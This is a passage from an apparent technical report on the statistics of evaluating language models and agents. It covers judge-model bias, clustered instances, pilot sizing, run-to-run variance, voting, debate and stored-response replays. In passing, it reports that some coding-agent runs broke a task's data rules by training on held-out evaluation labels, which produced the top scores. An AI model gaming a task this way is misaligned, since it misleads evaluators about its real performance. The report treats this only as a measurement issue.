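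The choice of test has a modest effect on power. Kotawala simulated comparisons of 500 instances designed for 80% power. Median power was 79% for the large-sample and mid-p tests and 76% for the exact test, which would need about 10% more instances to match them. The choice can still decide a borderline case on a large benchmark. For example, the exact test raises the p-value of the HellaSwag gap mentioned earlier from 0.049 to 0.054.

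For planning, the number of instances on which two methods disagree matters more than the choice of test. If they disagree on 10% of instances, a 50-instance comparison has a 62% chance of producing five or fewer disagreements. With so few, the exact test can't detect a difference even if every disagreement favors the same method.

### Scores from a model judge

Researchers who use a model as a judge often check it against a small set of human scores, report high agreement, and then run significance tests on the judge's scores as if people had given them. The evalstats paper simulated this practice using biased judges to compare equally good methods. On five-point ratings, false positives were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually describe as almost perfect. With right-or-wrong scores, higher agreement reduced the risk, but one simulated judge with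 a Cohen's κ (agreement beyond chance) of 0.81 led to false positives about 37% of the time.

This is likely because a consistent judge adds little random noise, so a small bias towards one method's style is easier to mistake for a real difference. Adding instances makes this worse because it reduces the noise but not the bias.

The paper's remedy is prediction-powered inference. People score a random subset of the instances, and the analysis uses that subset to estimate the judge's error and correct for it. If people score n of the N instances, and r is the correlation between human and judge scores, the combined data are worth about

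n / (1 − r²(1 − n/N))

human-scored instances. With 1,000 instances, 50 of them scored by people, and an r² of 0.4, that comes to 81. An evaluator who put N = 1,000 into the sample-size formula would greatly overestimate the power of the comparison. The paper advises an r² of at least 0.4 and at least 30 human scores per method, on the same instances for every method in a paired comparison.

In a demonstration with synthetic data, a judge that favoured long answers scored two versions of a writing assistant on 60 transcripts. The version with plainer, shorter writing was truly 1.5 points better on a 25-point scale, but the judge scored it 0.08 points lower than the other. Correcting the judge's scores with 15 human scores per version gave an estimated gain of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

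### Instances that share a source

Many benchmarks contain groups of related instances, such as questions about one passage, variants of one template, or bugs from one software repository. A method that answers one question about a passage correctly will tend to answer the others correctly too, so a second question about that passage adds less information than a question about a new one would.

The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the share of the score variance that lies between sources. With V instances from each source (V is a count here, not the paired variance of earlier sections), the variance of the average score is larger than for unrelated instances by the *design effect*:

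1 + (V − 1)ρ.

The instances are effectively unrelated at ρ = 0, while at ρ = 1 the design effect is V and each source counts as a single instance. Dividing N by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent instances. Multiplying the N from the sample-size formula by the design effect gives the number of instances to collect.

Miller measured the effect on real scores from Anthropic's models by comparing ordinary standard errors with *clustered* ones, which allow for correlation within each group. Squaring the ratio gives the design effect:

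| Benchmark | Questions | Sources | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM (mathematics) | 2,500 | 250 problems, translated | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H, but its effective number of independent questions is far smaller. Clustered standard errors also need a reasonable number of sources. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, these standard errors were too small when there were few sources, and only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage.

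### Predicting the loss of precision in advance

Evaluators would like to know the design effect before paying for an evaluation. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how well pilot data can predict it. The main test used GSM-Symbolic, which turns grade-school problems into templates and generates many variants of each. A small Qwen mathematics model answered every variant 64 times. Qiu then simulated evaluations of 100 problems, with 16 attempts at each, and varied only the number of templates:

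| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage of ordinary 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 51% |

All four designs use the same number of calls. The ordinary intervals were about equally wide in each, so with ten templates they missed the true score about half the time. Extra variants can't make up for too few templates. Going from five to ten variants per template doubles the number of calls but reduces the standard deviation by only about 2%.

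Qiu estimated ρ from templates based on 15 original questions and checked the prediction on templates from the other 85. The median estimate was 0.74, so the design effect predicts that the standard deviation for ten templates is √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or 2.77, times that for 100. The measured ratio was 3.52. The design-effect formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates, but the 100-template evaluations used a large part of the pool, which made them unusually similar to one another. A finite-population correction, which multiplies the between-source variance by the share of sources left out of the sample, raises the predicted ratio to 3.49. These figures are medians over 20 random splits of the data, and predictions from single splits ranged from 13% too low to 16% too high.

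The uncorrected factor is still right for widening an ordinary interval, because the ordinary standard error also assumes an endless supply. Multiplying by it restored coverage to between 93% and 98%. Resampling whole templates from the evaluation itself gave only 85% coverage with ten templates, because ten are too few to estimate well how much templates differ.

Qiu's other main test shows that existing public results may serve as the pilot. SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from 12 repositories, and results for many earlier systems are public. Qiu used ten randomly chosen systems to plan a 40-task evaluation and checked the predictions on 119 others. The typical ρ was only 0.037, but with 20 tasks from each of two repositories, the predicted standard deviation was still 1.27 times that of 40 random tasks. The median measured ratio was 1.25, so the 40 tasks were worth about 26 random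 ones. Three earlier systems gave nearly as good a prediction as ten. With all 40 tasks from one repository, the prediction was less accurate (1.24 against a measured 1.16), and intervals from resampling repositories had zero coverage.

The prediction is for a typical system, and with two repositories the ratio ranged from 1.13 to 1.37 for the middle half of the systems. Choosing repositories with equal probability also lowered the average score by three to four points relative to the full benchmark, a bias that the design effect doesn't measure.

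The method failed for pass@16, a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. Pilot estimates of ρ ranged from 0 to 0.61. The predicted ratio for ten templates was 1.89, but the measured ratio was 2.39, and the widened intervals covered the true score only 85% of the time with 20 templates and 76% with ten. Qiu suggests that the pilot had too little data for a score that depends on all 16 attempts together, or that the simple formula leaves out parts of the design that matter more for such scores. A larger pilot of 24 questions raised coverage only to 88% and 82%. A majority vote also depends on all its calls together, so a ρ estimated from single calls may not apply to voting.

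### Which groups matter in a comparison

Qiu warns that, with few templates, differences of ten points or more between systems can be noise. This is true if the systems are tested on different subsets. When both are tested on the same problems, the difficulty of each template partly cancels, and the relevant ρ is that of the paired differences. This ρ is high only if one system's advantage over the other varies from template to template.

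Kotawala estimated this ρ for pairs of neighbouring models on the MMLU-Pro leaderboard, treating the benchmark's 14 subjects as sources. The median was only 0.001, but this still gives a design effect of nearly 2 because each subject has about 859 questions. For one pair, ρ was 0.036 and the design effect was 31.5, which raised the required number of questions from 432 to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains. With the correction, six of the nine pairs had too few questions, up from four.

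The correction makes sense for predicting which model would win on new subjects. If the benchmark always has the same subjects in the same proportions, differences between them add no sampling noise, and the smaller figure is closer to the truth. Qiu shows this with MATH-500, grouping problems by subject and difficulty. When the mix of groups changed between draws, the design effect predicted the loss of precision fairly well (3.14 against 2.87), but fixing the mix removed the loss entirely. Evaluators should therefore fix the mix of subjects and difficulty levels first, then estimate ρ for the sources that would still change in a new sample.

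### How far to trust a pilot

A 50-instance pilot gives only a rough estimate of d. With 10 disagreements, the standard error is 0.057 and the Wilson interval runs from 0.11 to 0.33. The required N for a five-point difference could then be from about 350 to 1,040.

If the true value of d is 0.20, the evaluator needs about 630 instances. With a pilot estimate one standard error too low, the evaluator will choose 450 and have 67% power instead of 80%. With an estimate two standard errors too low, the evaluator will choose about 270 and have 46% power. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of d would take a pilot of 400 instances, almost two-thirds as many as the main evaluation needs. A sensible compromise is to plan with a value from the upper part of the interval and include the pilot in the budget.

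A pilot is even less suitable for choosing δ. With 50 instances and d = 0.20, the estimated gain has a standard error of about 6.3 points, which is larger than most gains an evaluator would want to detect.

Small errors in estimating the correlation between two methods' scores matter more when the methods behave alike. The two models Kotawala compared on HellaSwag had scores with a correlation of 0.81. If the correlation were 0.91, the comparison would need only about half as many questions.

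Estimating ρ requires several instances from each of many sources. With six original questions in the GSM-Symbolic pilot, most predictions for ten templates fell between 38% too low and 20% too high. With 15, the range was 11% too low to 16% too high, and using 24 hardly improved the predictions. Miller likewise recommends drawing whole groups for a pilot, because single questions from many passages provide no information about correlation within a passage.

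Pilot data can also overlap with the main data in easily missed ways. Qiu first split the templates by difficulty level, but templates at different levels came from the same original questions, so 28 to 37 questions appeared on both sides of the split. Removing the overlap left the single-attempt results unchanged but lowered pass@16 coverage for ten templates from 80% to 76%.

The pilot took 2,560 calls, more than the 1,600 needed for a 100-problem evaluation, so it is worth running only if the team will reuse the estimates in many later evaluations.

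### A parallel from human annotation

People who collect human ratings must also choose between more items and more ratings per item. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) fitted a simulator to datasets such as a set of 107,620 online comments, each rated for toxicity by five people. They generated simulated human ratings, responses from an ideal model with the same distribution, and responses from a slightly distorted model. They then varied the number of items and responses per item, and tested whether the ideal model was significantly better than the distorted one.

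The best split between items and responses per item depended on the measure. For the average distance between a model's mean response and the mean human rating, shifting a fixed budget towards more responses per item, up to 100, gave stronger results. Even with 1,000 items, reaching significance took at least 25 responses per item. For the share of items on which one model came closer than the other, adding items worked better.

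The first result does not contradict the rule that one run per instance is best when instances are free, which applies only when repetition leaves the expected score unchanged. Homan and colleagues average the responses before calculating the error, so more responses change the expected error. Their responses per item are therefore more like the calls inside a vote (m) than repeated runs (R), and the study gives no reason to run a complete multi-call method many times on each instance.

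### Assumptions that simulations inherit

Homan and colleagues chose their probability distributions by comparing graphs with the data, and no dataset had enough ratings per item to check how ratings of a single item vary. They also treated every item's ratings as independent, although the same person may rate many items. Different assumptions could change the best split.

Simulations of right-or-wrong scores usually treat runs as independent coin tosses. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, report that repeated real evaluations often vary more than this, especially with agents. A statistical model with a parameter for this extra variation fitted much better on both AIME 2025 and Toolathlon, an agent benchmark. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a similar pattern on GAIA, another agent benchmark, where success rates clustered at the extremes and a model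 with extra variation again fitted better. An interval with perfect coverage in a coin-toss simulation could therefore be too narrow for such agents.

Resampling real scores avoids inventing a distribution, but it treats the stored data as the whole population. When Kotawala drew samples of the recommended size and found significant differences about 80% of the time, the true gap was the one already observed in the full data. The test confirmed the formula's arithmetic but couldn't show whether an evaluator's guess at δ for a new method would be right. The support-ticket example has a similar limit, because a sample of 80 from a pool of 120 may resemble the pool more closely than 80 new tickets would. Qiu's SWE-bench predictions concern 12 Python repositories, and resampling can't show how much an agent's score would change on a thirteenth, or on code in another language.

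## Repeated-run experiments: how much scores move when nothing changes

A simulation needs the within-instance variance as an input, and measuring that variance requires running the same method on the same instances more than once. Several teams have done this on a large scale, mostly with single models and tool-using agents. The results vary widely. Repetition barely helps on one benchmark, while telling two agents apart on another task would take more than a hundred runs.

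### Ten runs of every coding agent

The 60,000 runs by Bjarnason and colleagues covered 12 configurations, with three models each tested in two agent programs at two temperatures. Every configuration attempted the 500 SWE-Bench-Verified tasks ten times. A configuration's best and worst overall scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. For example, Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym program averaged 23.9%, with scores ranging from 21.4% to 26.4%.

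The range of scores tends to widen with more runs, so the standard deviation is more useful for planning. The standard deviation was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent will differ by at least two points about 35% of the time and by at least three points about 16% of the time. A three-point gain based on one run of each agent is therefore weak evidence that one agent is better, even on these 500 tasks.

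Squaring the standard deviation of the score across runs and multiplying by 500, the number of tasks, gives the average within-instance variance. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so its within-instance variance was about 0.11, half of the total variance. Devstral-2 in a simpler program solved 63.5% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, and its within-instance share was only about a quarter. Consistent with this difference, over five attempts DeepSWE-preview would solve about 37% of the tasks in some attempts but not others, compared with 27% for Devstral-2.

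Bjarnason and colleagues calculate the number of complete benchmark runs each agent needs as 2 × 7.85 × SD²/δ², where SD is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the difference to detect. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point difference takes nine runs per agent, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36. Detecting one point would take eight runs per agent at the lowest standard deviation they observed and 51 at the highest. Running two agents nine times each on 500 tasks takes 9,000 attempts, or about 3.8 billion tokens at the study's average attempt length.

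### Five runs of sixteen models

Zhou and colleagues gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode. They used two prompts and ran each model five times per problem and prompt, usually at temperature 0.3, for a total of 15,840 runs. With the more detailed prompt, about 80% of problems had the same outcome in all five runs. The median intraclass correlation, with each problem's runs as a group, was 0.744. (The medians leave out two models that ran with inconsistent or uncontrollable settings.)

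About three-quarters of a typical model's score variance therefore came from differences between problems, which repeated runs can't reduce. Unlimited runs would narrow the confidence interval for accuracy by only 14% for the median model, and by 23% for the noisiest model, Gemini 3 Flash. The shorter prompt gave similar results.

The same data show how much the choice of interval matters. GPT-4.1 solved 59.6% of problems over 495 runs with the detailed prompt, and Zhou and colleagues calculated its 95% interval in three ways:

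| Calculation | Width (points) | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| Treat all 495 runs as independent | 8.6 | neither purpose |
| Resample problems, then runs | 18.2 | new problems of the same kind |
| Hold problems fixed, count only run noise | 4.1 | these 99 problems |

A paired analysis that resampled the problems could not distinguish 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard.

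### Why Wang found more noise within instances

Wang reports a larger gain from averaging than the 14% limit seems to allow. Across many benchmarks, Wang found that the within-instance noise in a comparison of two models usually exceeded the between-instance noise. On MATH500, with about 1,000 answers per problem from each model, the between-instance standard error was typically less than half the within-instance one. It was about a sixth in a SWE-Bench-Verified comparison of two training methods that started from the same model. Averaging each method's scores over five consecutive saved versions of the model raised the z-score of the difference from 1.7 to 3.5.

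But Zhou and colleagues' 14% applies to the accuracy of one model, while Wang measured differences between two models on the same questions. Pairing cancels shared difficulty and leaves run noise untouched. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini illustrate the effect. In Zhou and colleagues' data their within-instance variances were 0.055 and 0.041, which add up to 0.096 in a comparison. Their between-instance variances were 0.188 and 0.203, and the amount that remains after pairing depends on how strongly the two models' expected scores correlate across problems. The paper doesn't report that correlation, so this table tries several values:

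| Correlation of expected scores | Between-instance variance of the difference | Within-instance variance of the difference | Most that repetition can narrow the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.391 | 0.096 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.196 | 0.096 | 18% |
| 0.75 | 0.098 | 0.096 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.039 | 0.096 | 46% |

Pairing alone probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement. Wang's rule of thumb, that the paired variance is about p(1−p), implies a correlation of roughly 0.63 for these two models. The between-instance variance would then be about 0.145, still larger than the within-instance variance of 0.096, and repetition could narrow the interval by about 22%.

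Temperature explains much of the remaining difference. Wang found more within-instance noise at temperatures of 0.7 to 1, whereas Zhou and colleagues mostly used 0.3. The CRUXEval results described earlier show how much temperature can change the share of noise that arises within instances. The LeetCode problems also divided sharply into ones a model nearly always solved and ones it nearly always failed. Zhou and colleagues expect repetition to help more on a benchmark with more problems of intermediate difficulty.

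The two sets of measurements are therefore compatible. Repeating runs does little to improve the estimate of one model's accuracy at a low temperature, but it can make a comparison between similar systems at ordinary temperatures much more precise. A comparison between two variants of the same agent is likely to be closer to Wang's results than to the 14% limit.

### Error bars built only from repeated runs

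Some benchmarks calculate their error bars from the spread of repeated runs on a fixed set of tasks. Wang calls this incorrect for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, because the error bars leave out the uncertainty from sampling the tasks. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Solomon Messing makes the same criticism and quotes OpenAI's warning that resampling only the attempts "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals".

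Zhou and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets for each of three models, with the same numbers of problems and runs as in their experiment. Intervals based only on run noise contained the model's accuracy on the 99 problems at hand in at least 91% of datasets, but contained its accuracy on the wider population of problems in only 12% to 48%.

Run-only bars are right when the benchmark's own tasks are what matters, as in Wang's examples of a driving test whose questions are public and a set of important open problems. Run-only bars also show whether two agents on a leaderboard might swap places if the organisers ran the same tasks again. Most people read a leaderboard as evidence of general ability, though, so Wang's objection applies to the usual interpretation. *Incorrect* is too strong for an interval that the publisher clearly labels as covering only reruns of the same tasks.

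An evaluator can report uncertainty both with the tasks fixed and with the tasks resampled. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a test of agents on physics engineering, ran one agent three times on each of its 26 tasks. With the tasks fixed, the 95% interval for the average score was 0.305 to 0.326. A second analysis also resampled the tasks.

The formula that Bjarnason and colleagues use for the number of runs has no between-instance term either, so its figure of nine runs to detect a two-point difference applies only to the 500 tasks in the benchmark. For a claim about similar tasks, the difference that nine runs can detect also depends on ω², the between-instance variance of the difference. If ω² is 0.05, as in the earlier budget example, the smallest detectable difference is 3.4 points with nine runs of each agent and 2.8 points with unlimited runs. If the between-instance standard error is a sixth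 of the single-run noise, as in Wang's comparison of two training methods, nine runs can detect a difference of 2.2 points. Omitting the term therefore matters little when comparing close variants of one agent, but a great deal when the agents succeed on different tasks.

### Fifty-two runs on a single task

A team choosing an agent for its own work may care about only one task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts whether a US flight will leave late. They scored each finished program by its AUC on a million flights the agents never saw. AUC is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Three agent programs, each with two models, made 52 runs apiece with the settings fixed.

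Scores from identical runs had a typical standard deviation of 0.0107, while the averages of the six combinations spanned only 0.0095. If two agents on the same model were compared by averaging three runs of each, the weaker agent would have the higher average in 28% to 44% of possible draws.

With one task there is no between-instance term, and the number of runs depends only on the run noise and the difference to detect. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka use the usual formula for 80% power, rounded to 16 × SD²/difference². A further 156 runs tested the three agents with a larger model, GLM-5.3:

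| Comparison | Observed difference in AUC | Runs needed of each |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 and the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0091 | 21 |
| Best and worst agent with GLM-5.3 | 0.0067 | 39 |
| Best and worst agent with DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.0053 | 66 |
| Best and worst agent with GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0039 | 113 |

The sample sizes needed to compare agents may actually be larger, because Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka picked out the widest gaps after seeing the results, and such gaps tend to exceed the true differences. The larger model's advantage is well established, at 7.1 standard errors from zero over all the runs, but a team that ran each model once would still see the smaller one win 28% of the time.

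A few unusual runs can also inflate the required sample size. Ten of the 312 runs in the main experiment broke the task's data rules, for instance by training on labelled flights reserved for evaluation, and these ten included the seven highest scores. Keeping the ten runs raises the typical standard deviation from 0.0107 to 0.0133 and the required number of runs by about 55%, but hardly changes the spread between the combinations' averages. An evaluator should decide how to treat invalid runs before calculating a sample size.

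No number of runs on this task can show which agent is better at other work. Even on flights from the following year, the programs kept only a third of their improvement over the starting code, and the larger model's advantage fell from 0.87 to 0.44 run-to-run standard deviations.

### Consistent failures and unfinished runs

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran every question 64 times. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, on the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set, and eight systems on 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires finding and combining facts from several documents. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77.

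Mustahsan and colleagues interpret a high correlation as a sign of a consistent agent, but that can be misleading. Their results for the 26 hardest GAIA questions imply these variances:

| Model | Accuracy | Between-instance variance | Within-instance variance | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.019 | 0.044 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.160 | 0.094 | 0.63 |

GPT-5 has twice the intraclass correlation of GPT-4o, which the researchers interpret as greater consistency, but its results also vary twice as much between runs on the same question. GPT-4o fails almost every time, so its results vary little between questions or between runs, and most of the variance that remains is run noise. Someone planning a comparison needs both variances, because the correlation depends only on their ratio.

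Some runs produce no score. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, gave agents four scientific tasks, such as estimating the redshifts of galaxies, for which a published specialist model was available. They tested 432 configurations on each task, changing the model, the time limit, the instructions and other settings, and ran each configuration five times. In 42% of cases, a configuration finished in some runs but not in others. The figure ranged from 18% to 72% across tasks.

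Scores also varied among the runs that finished and made a genuine attempt. Differences between runs of the same configuration accounted for 53.9% of the variance, and differences between configurations accounted for 46.1%. Averaging five runs would raise the configurations' share to about 81%, which fits the researchers' advice to use about five. Their intraclass correlation groups runs by configuration, not by instance, so it can't be used in the formula for dividing a budget between instances and runs.

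Leaving out unfinished runs can distort a comparison. When Wiedmann and colleagues gave the small and medium models more time, the agents finished more often, but the average score of the finished runs fell. An evaluator who looked only at finished runs would conclude that the extra time made the agents worse. Mustahsan and colleagues instead counted a timeout as a wrong answer, which is simpler and keeps every instance in the paired comparison.

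### Prompt wording and other choices

Messing measured several sources of variation that repeating an identical run doesn't capture, such as prompt wording. On 200 MMLU questions, average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. Prompt wording, including its interactions with other factors, accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average score, while differences between questions accounted for about 80%.

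That small share depends on which wordings the evaluator counts as equivalent. Messing excluded a fifth wording, which omitted the instruction to answer with a letter and led to many truncated responses. Scoring those responses as wrong would have raised the share for prompt wording to 70%.

When a judge model assigns the scores, the choice of judge can matter much more. Messing had three judges assess 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges, including in how they scored particular responses and wordings, made up 73% of the variance, while wording alone made up less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% but take nine times as many judge calls. Going up to five wordings and repeating every judgement eight times would cut it by only another 5% and take 120 times as many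 calls as one judge and one wording.

For agents, Messing treats the harness, the program that manages a model's tools and context, as part of the prompt. The published intervals for Terminal-Bench 2.0, which account only for variation between runs, separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Messing's intervals, which allow for variation between tasks and harnesses, separate none. The effect of a harness differed between models with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Comparing two models in only one harness therefore adds an error of about 4.9 points (3.5 × √2) to a claim that should hold across harnesses, and neither more tasks nor more runs will reduce it. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also found that the benefit of a larger model depended on the agent program, with switching to the larger model raising the AUC by 0.0152 in one program and by 0.0055 in another.

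Wording effects cancel in a paired comparison if they help or hurt both methods equally. Equal effects are reasonable to expect when both methods use the same prompt, but less so for debate, where the model also gets instructions for reading and answering the other agents. An evaluator who wants to claim that debate works in general should try several versions of those instructions.

### Estimating both variances from two or three runs

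Two runs of each method on every pilot instance are enough for the estimates described earlier. With right-or-wrong scores, the within-instance variance is half the share of instances on which a method's two runs disagree.

Suppose A's two runs disagree on 24 of 100 instances and B's on 16, and the difference between their two-run averages has a variance of 0.20 across instances. Halving the disagreement rates gives a σ_A² of 0.12 and a σ_B² of 0.08. Subtracting half of each variance from 0.20 leaves an ω² of 0.10. With one run of each method, V would be 0.30, so the second run reduces the minimum detectable difference by 18%. Unlimited runs would reduce it by 42% compared with one run. If instances can receive partial credit, the evaluator instead estimates σ_A² and σ_B² by taking the sample variance of each method's runs on each instance and averaging over instances.

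The subtraction is easy to forget. Mustahsan and colleagues left out the equivalent correction for one method. They used the raw variance of the question averages, which still contains run noise when there are few runs, and their estimated intraclass correlations fell as they added runs. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, the estimate fell from 0.43 with two runs to 0.30 with 64. They concluded that a stable estimate takes eight to 16 runs on easier questions and at least 32 on hard ones. But the run noise alone would give estimates of about 0.48 with two runs and 0.35 with eight, close to their reported 0.43 and 0.34. Much of the apparent need for extra runs would disappear with the correction.

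The correction matters even more in a paired comparison, where the between-instance variance is often small. Wang tested the correction on MATH500 with five answers per question. Without it, the typical error in the estimate of ω² was 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

The evaluator should also calculate run noise instance by instance instead of taking the standard deviation of a few overall scores. If ten overall scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.7. In Wang's example, with 100 questions, five runs and a 50% chance of success on every question, the instance-level estimate has about 500 times less sampling variance than the estimate from overall scores. That is a favourable case, and with a 90% chance of success it would have about 30 times less.

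Even with a good method, a pilot of about 50 problems can only show whether repetition is likely to make a small or a large difference. Zhou and colleagues estimated the variance ceiling from two or three runs on half of their problems and compared it with the value from the other half. The ceiling was typically about 1.34, where 1 would mean that repetition doesn't help at all. The average error was about 0.26 with two runs and 0.18 to 0.25 with three, so a third run helps somewhat. Using all five runs on both halves still left an error of 0.16, because the two halves contained different problems.

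All of this assumes the runs are independent. A provider that stores and reuses responses would make a method look steadier than it is. A hosted model can also change during the experiment, so alternating between the two methods is safer than finishing all of one method's runs first.

### What is still unmeasured for voting and debate

None of the large experiments repeated a complete vote or debate, and the figures for single calls don't apply to a vote. On a two-option question that a model answers correctly 60% of the time, the within-instance variance is 0.24 for a single call and about 0.11 for a 40-call vote. At 75%, the variances are 0.19 and almost zero, respectively. The remaining run noise in a vote comes mainly from questions whose leading answers are nearly tied, and their number depends on the model and the dataset. Voting also pushes expected scores towards 0 or 1, which can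 increase the variance between instances.

The size of the difference can change as well. Wang imagines one model that is right 60% of the time on every question and another that is right 90%. The gap is 30 points with single calls, but both models approach 100% with enough votes. An estimate of δ or ω² from single calls would be useless for planning a comparison of the two voting systems.

Some smaller studies have repeated debates. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) ran each setup three times and reported standard deviations of 0.5 to 4.8 points for debate. The highest, 4.8, came from scores of 63%, 65% and 54%. The paper divides by the number of runs, whereas the usual sample formula gives 5.9. With three runs, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation would be about 3 to 37 points, which is too wide to be much use for choosing a sample size. Three runs were still enough to show a very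 large difference. On a set of hard arithmetic problems, a Ministral model averaged 20.7% with debate and 48.3% when it revised its answers alone.

*MADIAVE* compared how much scores varied between runs before and after one round of debate. For the weakest of four models, debate raised average accuracy from 46.7% to 53.9%, but the standard deviation between runs also rose, from 2.7 to 3.9 points. For the three stronger models, scores tended to vary slightly less after debate. The effect of debate on run-to-run variation may therefore depend on the model.

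These debate figures are standard deviations of overall scores, so they don't measure how much debate's advantage over a simpler method varies from question to question. Measuring that variation, ω², requires a paired pilot with repeated runs. With two runs on each of 100 questions, the pilot would need 200 calls for the single-call baseline, 1,800 for a nine-call debate and 8,000 for a 40-call vote.

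## Replays of stored outputs: reusing calls and stopping early

The voting pilot just described would leave 80 stored answers to each of 100 questions. Researchers can also use a *response pool* like this to score the single call and votes of many other sizes, so they wouldn't need the 200 calls for the single-call baseline. They would still need the 1,800 debate calls, because separately written answers can't be combined into a debate.

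### One pool, several methods

Suppose an evaluator stores 20 independent answers to each question. The score for a single call is the share of the 20 that are correct. To score a 5-call vote, the evaluator draws five of the 20 without replacement, takes the vote, and repeats this for other sets of five. A 17-call vote works the same way.

The simplest case is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. If c of the n stored answers are correct, the estimate is

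pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of subsets that contain only wrong answers. With 8 correct answers out of 20 and k = 5, it is 792/15,504, so pass@5 is 94.9%. A common shortcut treats the observed 40% as the true success rate and calculates 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92.2%. On average, the shortcut gives too low a figure.

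A vote also depends on which wrong answers agree, so the evaluator has to keep the answers themselves. Gui and colleagues define *Plurality-U* as the average score of the vote over every possible subset of k stored answers. In the gem question from the start of the report, suppose five stored answers are 595, 595, 225, 225 and 455, where 595 is correct. There are ten ways to choose three of them:

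| Answers drawn | Subsets | Score of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 595 twice and one wrong answer | 3 | 1 |
| 595, 225 and 455 | 4 | 1/3 (three-way tie) |
| 595 and 225 twice | 2 | 0 |
| 225 twice and 455 | 1 | 0 |

Plurality-U is (3 + 4/3)/10, or 43.3%. A single call scores 40% on the same pool, and pass@3 is 90%.

Any three independent answers form a three-call vote, so each of the ten subsets has the same expected score as a fresh vote. Their average is therefore unbiased. It is also less noisy than a single vote because it doesn't depend on which three answers are drawn from the pool. A single vote from this pool could have scored 0, 1/3 or 1.

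Listing every subset soon becomes impractical, since even 20 answers have 167,960 subsets of nine. Gui and colleagues' algorithm computes the exact average using only the number of times each answer occurs. In their timing tests, it was faster than drawing 2,000 random subsets in 14 of 15 settings.

### What a shared pool is worth

The subsets overlap, so ten subsets are not worth ten separate votes. A standard inequality for averages of this kind says that a pool of n answers is worth at least n/k separate runs of a k-call vote. The true figure is often higher. On a two-option question that a model answers correctly 60% of the time, 20 stored answers give these equivalents:

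| Method | Separate runs the pool is worth | Calls those runs would take |
|---|---|---|
| Single call | 20 | 20 |
| 5-call vote | 5.9 | 30 |
| 17-call vote | 1.6 | 27 |

Sharing helps even more when the evaluator compares two votes, because a pool that happens to contain many correct answers raises both scores. On this question, running each vote once on fresh answers takes 22 calls, and the difference between their scores has a run-to-run variance of 0.38. Scoring both votes from one pool of 20 answers reduces that variance to 0.03. The formula for V given earlier assumes independent runs, so it doesn't apply here. Instead, the evaluator should calculate the difference on each question and take the variance of those differences. Between-instance variance remains, and N is still the number of questions, however many subsets the calculation uses.

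Reusing stored answers helps less as the vote size approaches the pool size. Bahuguna's pools for the Llama model hold 64 answers per question, so each contains only one subset of 64, and the score for a 64-call vote is based on a single run per question.

A pool can also be used to score a vote whose size varies. In one of Bahuguna's replays, the method draws eight answers, returns the most common one if at least 75% agree, and otherwise takes a 64-call vote. For the Qwen model, it used about 40 answers per question on average and scored within 0.1 points of always using 64.

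Choosing the best method and scoring it on the same pool of outputs can overstate its accuracy. Bahuguna used the answer key to pick the best of seven vote sizes for each question, which appeared to raise Qwen's accuracy by 14 points over a single call. The gain was smaller when the choice was made on half of the answers and scored on the other half, and Bahuguna estimates the achievable gain at 10 to 12 points.

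### Comparing 9 votes with 17

Many published logs record only whether each answer was correct. Gui and colleagues asked what can be learned from such logs about the gain in accuracy from moving from 9 votes to 17, if the logs also give the numbers of answer options and invalid answers. Both votes draw on the same pool, so the arrangement of wrong answers must be the same for each. Finding the possible range of accuracy for each vote separately and subtracting one range from the other ignores this, because it allows the wrong answers to agree with one another in the 17-call vote and disagree in the 9-call vote. Requiring one consistent arrangement made the range for the average gain a median of 77.7% narrower on SuperGPQA and 72.3% narrower on 14 other pools.

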